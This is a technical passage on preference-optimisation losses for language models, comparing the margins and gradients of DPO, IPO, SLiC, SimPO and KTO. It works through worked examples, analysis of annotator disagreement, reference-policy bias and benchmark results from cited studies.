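Ordinary DPO on the same best UltraFeedback responses, with the worst ones as rejected, reached 36.5 on AlpacaEval 2, so SFT alone had achieved nearly all of the improvement from 12.7. SFT trailed DPO by more on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions (57.1 against 62.2), and on IFEval (74.1 against 77.4). SFT looks sufficient mainly when the chosen responses are clearly better than the model's own, or when the reference policy already produces good answers often, as in Tajwar and colleagues' average-length task.

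Training on the chosen response alone helps less once the model has learned from similar responses. After a first round of SFT on GPT-4o's solutions, Cai and colleagues' student models gained at most 1.6 points from a second round, and the 72B model lost 0.2. Adding failed programs from a 7B model as rejected responses raised the 72B model's score from 65.0% to 67.5%.

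## How large a margin do DPO, IPO and fixed-target losses ask for?

A pairwise loss is a curve over the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. Its slope at a given gap determines how hard a training step pushes the two responses apart, and training settles where the slope is zero, if such a point exists. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, showed that DPO, IPO and SLiC differ mainly in the shape of this curve. They treat each pair as a classification problem, in which the model gets the order either right or wrong. Counting errors gives a curve that is flat except for a jump at zero, so it has no useful slope. Statisticians replace it with a convex curve that slopes downward at zero. Among their standard choices, the logistic curve gives DPO, the squared curve gives IPO, and the hinge curve, which comes from support vector machines, gives SLiC.

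### Four losses and their slopes

Let $\Delta$ be the trained model's log-probability gap on a pair, $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ the reference policy's, and $h=\Delta-\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ the log-ratio gap. DPO's loss on the pair and its slope are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta h)=\log\!\big(1+e^{-\beta h}\big),\qquad \frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{dh}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$$

The weight $\sigma(-\beta h)$ shrinks as the gap widens but never reaches zero, so DPO never stops widening the gap. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight, the model could degenerate.

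IPO uses a parabola:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2,\qquad \frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}}{dh}=2\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)$$

Here $\tau$ is the weight of the KL penalty, as $\beta$ is in DPO. The loss falls until the gap reaches $1/(2\tau)$ and rises after that, so IPO widens gaps below this value and narrows gaps above it. Tang and colleagues write the same loss as $(\beta h-1)^2$, so their $\beta$ equals $2\tau$.

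The hinge loss of Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, stops at a threshold $\delta$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SLiC}}=\max(0,\ \delta-\Delta)-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_s\mid x)$$

The first term has a slope of -1 while $\Delta$ is below $\delta$ and zero after that. The second is ordinary SFT on a good response $y_s$, either from the SFT data or the best of several samples from the model. It keeps the model near its starting point without a second copy in memory. Once a pair has passed the threshold, only this SFT term still acts, as the gradients in *3D-Properties* (2024) show. Zhao and colleagues set $\delta$ to 1, so the first term stops acting when the chosen response is 2.7 times as likely as the rejected one. Their threshold applies to the plain log-probability gap, with no reference policy. The name SLiC is also used for a second loss with a different stopping point. Tang and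 colleagues put the hinge on the log-ratio gap, and *AMaPO* (2025), a paper on margins that vary by pair, also describes SLiC as a possible hinge version of DPO.

SimPO has no reference policy either. Its loss combines the gap per token, $d$, with the target margin $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta d-\gamma),\qquad d=\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}-\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|}$$

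| Loss | Gap it acts on | Slope | Where the push ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Log-ratio gap $h$ | $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$ | Nowhere |
| IPO | Log-ratio gap $h$ | $2\big(h-\frac{1}{2\tau}\big)$ | At $\frac{1}{2\tau}$, then it reverses |
| SLiC | Log-probability gap $\Delta$ | -1 below $\delta$, 0 above | At $\delta$ |
| SimPO | Per-token gap $d$ | $-\beta\,\sigma(\gamma-\beta d)$ | Nowhere |

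KTO, which learns from single responses, needs a different treatment.

The invented pair from the first section shows how much these losses can differ on the same model. The reference policy favoured the rejected response by 2, model C reduced this to 1, and model A reached a log-ratio gap of 17. The settings are $\beta=\tau=0.1$ for DPO and IPO, $\delta=1$ for SLiC, and $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$ for SimPO.

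| | Before training | Model C | Model A |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, weight $\sigma(-\beta h)$ | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| IPO, slope | -10 | -8 | +24 |
| SLiC, slope of the hinge | -1 | -1 | 0 |
| SimPO, weight $\sigma(\gamma-\beta d)$ | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

Model A's gap is 17, and DPO still widens it with a weight of about 0.15. The gap is 12 above IPO's target of 5, so IPO's next step narrows it. SLiC's hinge loss has zero gradient at this gap. SimPO still widens the gap almost as strongly as at the start, because model A's gap per token is only 0.075, below SimPO's margin of $\gamma/\beta = 0.5$.

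Model B has the same log-ratio gap as A, so IPO narrows its gap too. The update moves the parameters against the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability and along the gradient of the rejected response's. The chosen response is already 148 times less likely than under the reference policy, and this update will usually make it even less likely.

### Totals or averages per token

Widely used code for IPO has differed from the published loss. The 2024 version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* states that the IPO loss averages the log-probabilities over the tokens of a response, "as per the paper". But Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues derived a loss that uses their sum, which is the log-probability of the whole response.

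Averaging the log-ratios over tokens can reverse the direction of training. In model A, the chosen response gained 5 over 40 tokens, or 0.125 per token, and the rejected one lost 12 over 50 tokens, or 0.24 per token, so the averaged log-ratio gap is 0.365. With $\tau=0.1$ the target is still 5, but it is now 5 per token, so IPO would widen the gap, whereas the original loss would narrow it. Two responses of 45 tokens would need a total gap of about 225 to reach this target. Restoring the original target for responses of that length would require a $\tau$ of about 4.5. A published value of $\tau$ is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also states which version of the loss the code used.

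### The best gap when annotators disagree

So far, each pair has had one label. Suppose instead that a fraction $p$ of annotators prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ and the rest prefer $y_2$, and let $h$ be the log-ratio gap of $y_1$ over $y_2$. The average DPO loss and its slope are

$$-p\log\sigma(\beta h)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\beta h),\qquad \beta\big(\sigma(\beta h)-p\big)$$

The slope is zero when $\sigma(\beta h)=p$, which gives

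$$h^*_{\text{DPO}}=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For IPO, the average loss is $p\,(h-\frac{1}{2\tau})^2+(1-p)(h+\frac{1}{2\tau})^2$. Its slope is $2h-(2p-1)/\tau$, so

$$h^*_{\text{IPO}}=\frac{2p-1}{2\tau}$$

With $\beta=\tau=0.1$, the two formulas give these log-ratio gaps:

| Share preferring $y_1$ | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 4.1 | 1 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3 |
| 95% | 29.4 | 4.5 |
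| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | 5 |

Although an 80% majority is not overwhelming, DPO's optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the odds of $y_1$ against $y_2$ by $4^{10}$, or about a million. IPO's optimum multiplies them by 20. DPO's figure is so large partly because $\beta$ is small. PyTorch's documentation for its DPO loss gives 0.1 to 0.5 as the typical range for $\beta$, and at 0.5 DPO's optimal margin for the same majority is only 2.8, which multiplies the odds by 16.

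Equal values of $\beta$ and $\tau$ are therefore a poor basis for comparing the two methods. For small gaps, one can expand DPO's loss around zero:

$$\log\!\big(1+e^{-\beta h}\big)\approx\frac{\beta^2}{8}\Big(h-\frac{2}{\beta}\Big)^2+\text{constant}$$

This is an IPO loss with a target of $2/\beta$, so near the start of training DPO acts like IPO with $\tau=\beta/4$. This matches the table, where the DPO optimum at 60% is about four times the IPO optimum. Tang and colleagues use the same expansion to argue that every smooth loss in their family resembles IPO early in training, and that DPO needs a larger $\beta$ for the same strength of regularisation. However $\beta$ is tuned, the DPO optimum is infinite at 100%, while the IPO optimum stays finite.

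The IPO formula above applies when there are only two responses. With more, the optimal gap between any two is the difference between their average win rates against the whole pool, divided by $\tau$. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the gap cannot exceed $1/\tau$.

### The objection from unanimous labels

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues built IPO because of that last row. Their starting point is a general objective, in which the policy earns some function $\Psi$ of the probability that people prefer its response, minus the KL penalty:

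$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[\Psi\big(P(y\succ y')\big)\big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The response $y$ comes from the policy and $y'$ from whatever produced the data. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, setting $\Psi$ to the log-odds, $\Psi(q)=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, gives the same optimal policy as DPO and RLHF. The log-odds have no upper limit and rise very steeply near certainty. Moving a preference from 99% to 99.75% raises $\Psi$ by about as much as moving it from 50% to 80%, which is seldom what a developer wants.

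When one response is preferred 100% of the time, the reward difference is infinite and no finite penalty can balance it, so DPO's optimal policy gives the losing response a probability of zero, whatever the value of $\tau$. IPO takes $\Psi$ to be the identity function, so a response's reward is at most 1. In the simplest case, there are two responses, the reference policy gives each a probability of 50%, and everyone prefers $y_1$. DPO's optimal policy then always produces $y_1$, while IPO's produces it with probability $\sigma(0.5/\tau)$, which is 99.3% for $\tau=0.1$, 62% for $\tau=1$ and 51% for $\tau=10$.

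People seldom agree completely, but most preference data sets hold only one label per pair, so every pair appears unanimous. Even three independent labels on a pair whose true split is 80 to 20 have a 51% chance of all favouring the majority's choice. When the labels are unanimous, DPO's optimal gap is infinite, although the right gap for an 80 to 20 split is 13.9 at $\beta=0.1$. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) gives the same reason for preferring IPO, namely that DPO's implicit reward is unbounded and can outweigh the KL term.

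Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested the prediction on a toy problem with three responses and no prompts. One response won both of its comparisons, another won one, and the third won none. After 18,000 steps, DPO gave the winner all the probability at every value of $\tau$, while IPO stayed near the uniform reference policy when $\tau$ was large. In a further test, DPO eliminated a response because it had never won in the data. They consider this the more common danger, because in a large set of possible responses most appear rarely and many never win a comparison. None of these experiments used language models.

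### What limits DPO's gap in practice

A trained language model never reaches an infinite gap. One reason is that the push weakens so quickly. Take an idealised pair whose implicit margin $m=\beta h$ can move freely, at a speed proportional to the weight $\sigma(-m)$. After a time $t$, in suitable units, the margin satisfies

$$m+e^m-1=t$$

Reaching a margin of 4 takes about 7 times as long as reaching 2, and reaching 8 takes about 360 times as long as reaching 2. An ordinary run, which uses each pair a few times, ends long before the margin reaches 8. The slowdown is weaker with Adam, the usual optimiser, because Adam rescales its steps by the size of recent gradients, which partly compensates when the weights on the pairs' gradients shrink together.

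Early stopping thus helps keep the policy close to the reference model, which the KL penalty was supposed to do. But the final gap then depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as on $\beta$, so it no longer has the simple meaning it had in the formula.

Limited capacity also helps keep the margin finite. A network uses the same parameters for every pair, so it cannot set each gap separately unless it memorises the pairs. If brief answers beat long ones 80% of the time, the labels conflict, and the margin the network learns from brevity has a finite optimum, even though each label looks certain on its own. This effect weakens as the model becomes more able to memorise pairs.

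RLHF's separate reward model provides a similar safeguard. If all labels are 0 or 1, an ideal reward model would also produce infinite differences, but developers regularise reward models, which underfit in practice. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting keeps RLHF policies close to the reference policy, and that DPO loses this benefit because it has no separate reward model.

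DPO does better in experiments with language models than in the toy problem. Tang and colleagues trained models to summarise text with six curves and a wide range of $\beta$, and scored the results with an 11-billion-parameter preference model. With every curve, quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference, and the peaks were about equally high and came at about the same KL divergence. The squared loss did best with $\beta$ around 1 and most of the others, including DPO's, with $\beta$ around 10, a difference in the direction that the expansion predicts. In a second comparison, in which Google's PaLM 2 judged 2,000 summaries, the losses again performed about equally well, and the choice of $\beta$ mattered more. Tang and colleagues conclude that losses like DPO's are "reasonably well behaved" when preferences are not deterministic. These were small summarisation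 models by current standards, but the result suggests that a good $\beta$ and a good stopping point can make up for much of the difference between the curves.

IPO's finite target does not guarantee a policy close to the reference, because IPO controls only the gaps between responses in the data set. The KL penalty in RLHF instead averages over responses that the policy generates. Tang and colleagues found that the two kinds of restraint rose and fell together while the policy was near the reference, but not when it was far away.

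An example in the appendix of the IPO paper shows why. Suppose there are three possible responses, and the data compare only $y_1$ and $y_2$. If the reference policy is uniform, everyone prefers $y_1$ and $\tau$ is 0.1, then any policy that makes $y_1$ $e^5\approx 148$ times as likely as $y_2$ minimises IPO's loss. A policy can do this by answering $y_1$ about 99% of the time, but also by answering $y_3$, which no annotator has seen, 99% of the time and dividing the remaining 1% between $y_1$ and $y_2$ in that ratio. IPO has a single best policy only if the data cover every response that the reference policy can give.

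Zhao and colleagues ran into this problem in practice with the hinge loss. When they trained directly on people's comparisons of Reddit summaries, the loss fell as expected, but the model's summaries kept getting longer without levelling off. They suspected this was because the comparisons involved summaries from other models. Training converged reliably when they used pairs sampled from the model they had started from.

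### SimPO's target margin

SimPO keeps widening a pair's gap after it reaches the "target margin", whereas IPO has a gap at which training is finished. When a SimPO pair reaches the target, $\beta d=\gamma$ and its weight is $\sigma(0)=0.5$, the same as for a DPO pair before training. The $\gamma$ term shifts the logistic curve to the right, so each pair's weight stays high for longer.

If 80% of annotators prefer $y_1$, raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 raises the best value of $\beta d$ from 1.39 to 2.15. With unanimous labels, the best value is infinite for any $\gamma$. SimPO is therefore open to the same objection as DPO, and its loss lacks even a nominal KL penalty. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that a SimPO model could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate. They saw no such collapse in well-tuned runs, which they credit to small learning rates, varied data and the robustness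 of pretrained models.

The SimPO paper compares $\gamma$ to the "home advantage" in Bradley-Terry models of sport, where the visiting team has to be clearly better to have an even chance of winning. SimPO always gives this advantage to the rejected response.

Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5 and a $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5, so $\gamma/\beta$ lies between 0.2 and 0.75 per token. At 0.5 per token, two responses of 234 tokens each, the average length in Meta's comparisons, would differ by 117 in total log-probability. By comparison, DPO's optimum for an 80% majority was a change of 13.9.

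The evidence that $\gamma$ helps comes from a 2024 ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method at a time, on two versions of Mistral 7B. The "Base" version was first trained with SFT on public chat data, then on existing UltraFeedback pairs. The "Instruct" version was Mistral's own chat model, trained on pairs of responses sampled from that model. The scores are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

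| | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO with $\gamma=0$ | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| SimPO without division by length | 11.9 | 19.1 |

Removing the target margin $\gamma$ lowered the score by 4.7 points on the Base model and 1.2 on the Instruct model. Removing the division by length lowered it by 9.6 and 13.0 points, respectively, and led to long, repetitive answers. Without the target margin, SimPO lost most of its lead over DPO on the Base model but kept 4.1 of its 5.3 points on the Instruct model, so something else in the method accounts for most of the Instruct lead.

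Meng and colleagues also varied $\gamma$ on the Base model. As $\gamma$ increased, the model ordered a larger share of held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate rose and then fell. Larger values also lowered the average log-probability of the chosen responses. They suspect a trade-off between separating the pairs and keeping the model's probabilities well calibrated, which they left for later work. Both models are now old, and a single judge model scored the answers, but the experiment is a clear case of a larger target improving one measure of generalisation and harming another.

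### The reference policy as a hidden threshold

DPO has no target margin in its formula, but the reference policy's log-probability gap acts like the threshold in a ranking loss. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-\beta(\Delta-\Delta_{\text{ref}})})$, where $\Delta$ is the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected response under the model, and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is the same difference under the reference policy. Nobody chooses this threshold directly. It varies from pair to pair and is negative whenever the reference policy favours the rejected response.

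In a 2024 blog post, *Continued musing on DPO*, the machine-learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho examined the DPO loss by replacing its logistic curve with a hinge. The loss on a pair is then zero when $\Delta\ge\Delta_{\text{ref}}$. If the reference policy orders the pair wrongly, the new model may also order it wrongly, by no more than the same gap. If the reference policy orders it correctly, the new model must do so by at least the same gap.

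Cho also gives the reference policy a weight of its own, here $\alpha$, so that the loss depends on $\beta\Delta-\alpha\Delta_{\text{ref}}$. DPO fixes $\alpha=\beta$. He objects that two reference policies can rank every response identically and still set very different thresholds, because one is more sharply peaked than the other, and that a separate weight would let developers correct for this. Training usually starts from the reference policy, where $\Delta=\Delta_{\text{ref}}$, so under the logistic loss the starting weight of a pair is $\sigma\big((\alpha-\beta)\Delta_{\text{ref}}\big)$. For $\beta=0.1$ this gives:

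| $\alpha$ | Reference policy wrong by 10 | Reference policy right by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no reference policy) | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 (DPO) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

With a large $\alpha$, learning comes almost entirely from pairs that the reference policy already orders correctly, which Cho finds a strange way to regularise a model. With $\alpha=\beta$, his hinge version would learn almost nothing at the start, as he says, but this isn't true of DPO. DPO's loss starts at $\log 2\approx 0.69$, with a weight of one half on every pair, however wrong the reference policy is.

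The trouble for DPO comes later in training, because both the loss and the weight shrink while the log-ratio gap is still catching up with the reference policy's bias. For $\beta=0.1$:

| Bias towards the rejected response | Implicit margin at reversal | Loss at reversal | Weight at reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 47 | 4.7 | 0.009 | 0.009 |

A bias of 2, as in the worked example, is easy to overcome. With a bias of 47, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.09 by the time the model has overcome half of it. The model still favours the rejected response by 23.5 at that point, but someone watching the loss would think it had learned the pair.

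Biases of that size are common. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, found that $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ had a standard deviation of 46.7 for Llama 3 8B Instruct on a public preference data set. Much of this spread may reflect response length rather than quality. At about one unit of log-probability per token, as in the worked example, a 45-token difference in length produces a gap of about 45.

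They also ask how often the best policy would itself favour the rejected response. The optimum of the RLHF objective has the gap

$$\Delta^*=\Delta_{\text{ref}}+\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

which is negative if the reference policy's bias outweighs the reward difference divided by $\beta$. By their count this happens for 45.5% of pairs at $\beta=0.1$. The figure depends on the scale of the rewards. The reward term averaged only 0.20, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.02 and, under the Bradley-Terry model, to people choosing the better response 50.5% of the time. Real annotators probably agree more than that. If 80% of them preferred the chosen response, the term would be 13.9, and the share of such pairs would fall to roughly a third, assuming that the reference policy's gaps follow a normal distribution. That is still a lot of pairs.

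Yang and colleagues go further and claim that DPO and RLHF have the same objective only when no such pairs exist. This conflicts with a proposition in the IPO paper, under which the two have the same optimal policy whenever the reward model's loss has a minimum. The disagreement seems to come from different assumptions about the labels. Yang and colleagues take DPO's optimum to be an infinite gap, which is correct if annotators agree on every pair, and compare it with RLHF under finite rewards. If annotators are split as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, DPO's optimum is the $\Delta^*$ above, even when it is negative. The KL penalty is then meant to produce a policy that still favours some rejected responses when the reference policy strongly favours them. Whether that is a fault depends on how much one trusts the reference policy.

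IPO has the same hidden threshold, in a stricter form. Chen and colleagues point out that IPO's target for the model's own gap is $\Delta_{\text{ref}}+1/(2\tau)$, so training reverses a pair only if $1/(2\tau)$ exceeds the reference model's bias toward the rejected response. With $\tau=0.1$, a bias of 2 becomes a lead of 3, but a bias of 47 only shrinks to 42. IPO stops at that point, whereas DPO would keep pushing, however weakly. Overcoming a bias of 47 would take a $\tau$ below about 0.011, which would also loosen the restraint on all the other pairs. SimPO and the original form of SLiC avoid the problem because they have no reference policy in the gap.

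The remedy that Yang and colleagues propose, constrained preference optimisation, keeps the reference policy and subtracts an extra margin from DPO's:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta h-\gamma\Big[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}+\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big]\right)$$

The margin is larger for pairs whose responses are both unlikely under the reference policy. With a large enough $\gamma$, the optimal policy provably favours the chosen response in every training pair. However, the formula cannot work on whole responses if taken literally. In the worked example, the probabilities are $e^{-50}$ and $e^{-48}$, so the $\gamma$ of 0.25 from the experiments would give a margin of about $10^{21}$. The experiments presumably rescale the probabilities, perhaps by averaging the log-probabilities over tokens, which would give a margin of 1.5.

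These are their main results for Llama 3 8B Instruct. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are again corrected for length. Arena-Hard is a set of 500 difficult, mostly technical questions.

| | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 13.5 | 19.2 |
| IPO | 20.4 | 26.9 |
| DPO | 25.1 | 28.9 |
| SimPO | 25.9 | 30.0 |
| Constrained preference optimisation | 26.6 | 32.6 |

The lead over SimPO is small, and the two methods' 90% confidence intervals overlap on Arena-Hard. IPO scored lower than DPO on both benchmarks. It also did so in Meng and colleagues' 2024 comparison, by 3.3 to 6.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 across all four settings. IPO's finite target may have a theoretical advantage, but it has not so far produced better answers than DPO in these tests.

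The gains were much larger when Yang and colleagues deliberately spoiled the reference policy. They ran SFT on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then trained on the remaining pairs with their correct labels. DPO scored 17.2, 15.5 and 16.0 on AlpacaEval 2, while the constrained method scored 27.6, 27.4 and 24.3. During these runs, more of DPO's pairs got stuck between the reference policy's gap and zero, where the gap had improved but the policy still favoured the rejected response.

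The team also tried a simpler repair, replacing every negative $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ with zero and otherwise running ordinary DPO. This removes the negative thresholds directly, but it scored 23.9, against 34.0 for the constrained method under the same judge, GPT-4.1. If negative thresholds were the whole problem, the two scores should have been closer, so the extra margin probably helps for some other reason as well. The size of that margin also mattered, since lowering $\gamma$ from 0.25 to 0.15 reduced the constrained method's score from 34.0 to 26.3.

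## Does KTO learn a margin without paired responses?

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains a language model on single responses, each labelled "desirable" or "undesirable". Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed it because such labels are cheaper and more plentiful than comparisons. For example, a user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down has usually seen only one answer. KTO's loss never compares two responses, but training still creates a margin between desirable and undesirable ones because it pushes them in opposite directions from a shared reference point.

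### The value function and the two weights

KTO is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people value uncertain gains and losses relative to a reference point. In their 1992 version, a gain of size $g$ has the value $g^{0.88}$ and a loss of the same size has the value $-2.25\,g^{0.88}$, where 0.88 and 2.25 are median figures from experiments with monetary gambles. Doubling a gain therefore multiplies its value by only 1.84, and a loss counts more than twice as much as an equal gain.

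Ethayarajh and colleagues kept the reference point and the diminishing sensitivity. They replaced the power function, which made training numerically unstable, with the logistic function $\sigma$. Let $\rho=\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ be the log-ratio of a single response and $z_0$ the reference point. The loss on that response is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\big[1-\sigma(s)\big] & \text{if desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(s) & \text{if undesirable}\end{cases}\qquad s=\beta(\rho-z_0)$$

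Since $\beta\rho$ is the implicit reward, $s$ measures how far that reward lies above the reference point. The slopes are

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}}{d\rho}=\begin{cases}-\lambda_D\,\beta\,\sigma(s)\,\sigma(-s) & \text{if desirable}\\ +\lambda_U\,\beta\,\sigma(s)\,\sigma(-s) & \text{if undesirable}\end{cases}$$

A training step therefore always raises the log-probability of a desirable response and lowers that of an undesirable one.

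The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ replace the loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25. Both are 1 by default, so there is no loss aversion unless the user adds it. For data with $n_D$ desirable and $n_U$ undesirable responses, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping $\lambda_D n_D/(\lambda_U n_U)$ between 1 and 1.5. With one desirable response for every ten undesirable ones, $\lambda_D$ would be 10 to 15 if $\lambda_U$ is 1. This range favours gains, whereas Kahneman and Tversky found that people give more weight to losses. For tasks such as preventing toxic output, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest favouring losses instead. They also concede that people almost certainly judge text differently from gambles, so the link to psychology is loose.

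### The reference point

In theory, $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy. Measuring it would mean generating responses during training, which is slow, so KTO uses a shortcut. It takes a small batch of $m$ examples, matches each prompt with the next example's response, and averages the log-ratios:

$$\hat z_0=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}\right)$$

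The last prompt gets the first response. A question about pasta might get an answer about tax law. These mismatched responses give a rough estimate of how much training has changed the probability of such text in general. The properly matched responses would give a poor estimate, because they are often unusually good or bad and so have extreme log-ratios.

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that comparing a response's reward with the reference point $z_0$ makes the model learn what is specifically good about that response. If training made all text of that kind more likely, $z_0$ would rise too, and a desirable response would be no further above it. But the code does not compute a gradient through $z_0$, so the reference point changes only the size of a step, never its direction, and any pressure to learn what is specific to a good response is indirect.

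The estimate can also be too low, because training may make an undesirable response less likely after every prompt, including prompts it was not written for. If SFT on the same desirable responses came first, the estimate soon approaches zero, so one can fix it at zero and avoid the extra computation.

### One desirable and one undesirable response

KTO can treat the invented pair from the first section as two separate examples, with the chosen response as desirable and the rejected one as undesirable. In this illustration, $\beta=0.1$, both weights are 1, and the reference point is 2 for the trained models.

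| | Before training | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio $\rho$, desirable | 0 | 5 | -5 |
| Log-ratio $\rho$, undesirable | 0 | -12 | -22 |
| $s$, desirable | 0 | 0.3 | -0.7 |
| $s$, undesirable | 0 | -1.4 | -2.4 |
| Loss, desirable | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Loss, undesirable | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Weight $\sigma(s)\sigma(-s)$, desirable | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Weight $\sigma(s)\sigma(-s)$, undesirable | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

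For model A, the desirable response has $s=0.1\times(5-2)=0.3$ and a loss of $1-\sigma(0.3)=0.43$. Model A's two values of $s$ differ by $0.3-(-1.4)=1.7$, which equals the implicit margin because $z_0$ cancels.

Model B has the same implicit margin as model A, so DPO's loss is the same for both. KTO's total loss is 0.62 for A and 0.75 for B, because B's desirable response has fallen below the reference point. The next KTO step on B raises the desirable response almost three times as strongly as it lowers the undesirable one, whereas DPO weights the two equally. Likelihood displacement is still possible under KTO, however.

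The two losses add up to $1-[\sigma(s_w)-\sigma(s_l)]$, where $s_w$ is the sigmoid's input for the desirable response and $s_l$ is its input for the undesirable one. The sum starts at 1 and is below 1 exactly when the implicit margin is positive. If it falls to $L$, the margin is at least $2\log\frac{2-L}{L}$, or 2.2 for $L=0.5$. So KTO learns a margin when the data contain a good and a bad response to the same prompt. When each prompt has only one response, nothing guarantees a margin between that response and an alternative outside the data, and the model has to generalise from other prompts to produce one.

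Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, proved a similar result for ordinary binary classification, which uses $-\log\sigma$ where KTO uses $1-\sigma$. For implicit rewards $a$ (good response) and $b$ (bad response),

$$-\log\sigma(a-b)\;<\;-\log\sigma(a)-\log\sigma(-b)$$

because $(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{b})$ equals $1+e^{b-a}$ plus two positive terms. The left side is DPO's loss, so a low classification loss forces DPO's loss to be low too. For averages over a data set, the argument requires good and bad responses to the same kinds of prompts. If a chatbot writes well but codes badly, most of its thumbs-up will be on writing and most of its thumbs-down on code. Jung and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to thumbs-down examples whose prompts resemble those with thumbs-up.

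Jung and colleagues also show that the bound is tightest when the reference point is halfway between the two implicit rewards. In the example, the midpoint is -0.35 for model A and -1.35 for model B. In both models, the desirable response's reward is then 0.85 above the reference point and the undesirable response's reward is 0.85 below it, so the loss is the same for both. KTO's loss differs between the models because its reference point does not fall with the two rewards and never goes below zero. In practice, Jung and colleagues use a running average over the data set instead of each pair's own midpoint, which weakens this effect.

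### Is KTO a margin-based loss?

Yuan and colleagues include KTO in their general formula for margin-based losses, $m\big(h_w(\log\pi_w)-h_l(\log\pi_l)\big)$, where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. The sum of KTO's two terms fits this formula, with a logistic curve for each $h$ and $m$ as the identity. But they also say that KTO treats the two responses separately instead of considering their difference. *SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) contrasts KTO with preference-based methods such as DPO, and *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) leaves KTO out of the family of DPO-like losses it analyses. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists KTO under prospect theory, apart from the Bradley-Terry and squared-margin losses.

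KTO seems to produce a margin as a result of training rather than train on one directly. Deleting the undesirable response from the data leaves KTO's step on the desirable response unchanged, apart from a small change in $z_0$. DPO needs both responses to compute its loss, and the weight it gives each pair depends on both.

Yuan and colleagues analyse why the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses often rise or fall together. Their analysis depends on how strongly a loss raises the chosen response relative to how strongly it lowers the rejected one. This ratio is always 1 for DPO. For KTO, they find that it is proportional to $\lambda_D/\lambda_U$, and they draw no general conclusion because users tune these weights for each task. The slopes above show that the ratio also changes during training. With equal weights, it is 1 at the start, 1.5 in model A and 2.9 in model B.

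### Saturation at both ends

KTO's weight is largest at the reference point and shrinks in both directions, whereas DPO's weight shrinks only as the implicit margin increases, so it is largest for pairs the model gets badly wrong. In this table, "position" means $s$ for a desirable response under KTO and the implicit margin under DPO.

| Position | KTO weight | DPO weight |
|---|---|---|
| -4 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
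| -2 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Every response starts at zero, where KTO's weight is at its maximum. A response ends up far on the wrong side of zero only if training on other examples moves it there. Suppose that thousands of rude replies are labelled undesirable and one is labelled desirable by mistake. Training lowers the probability of rude replies in general, including the mislabelled one, and the weight of that reply shrinks until it hardly affects the model. DPO would put more and more weight on the equivalent pair.

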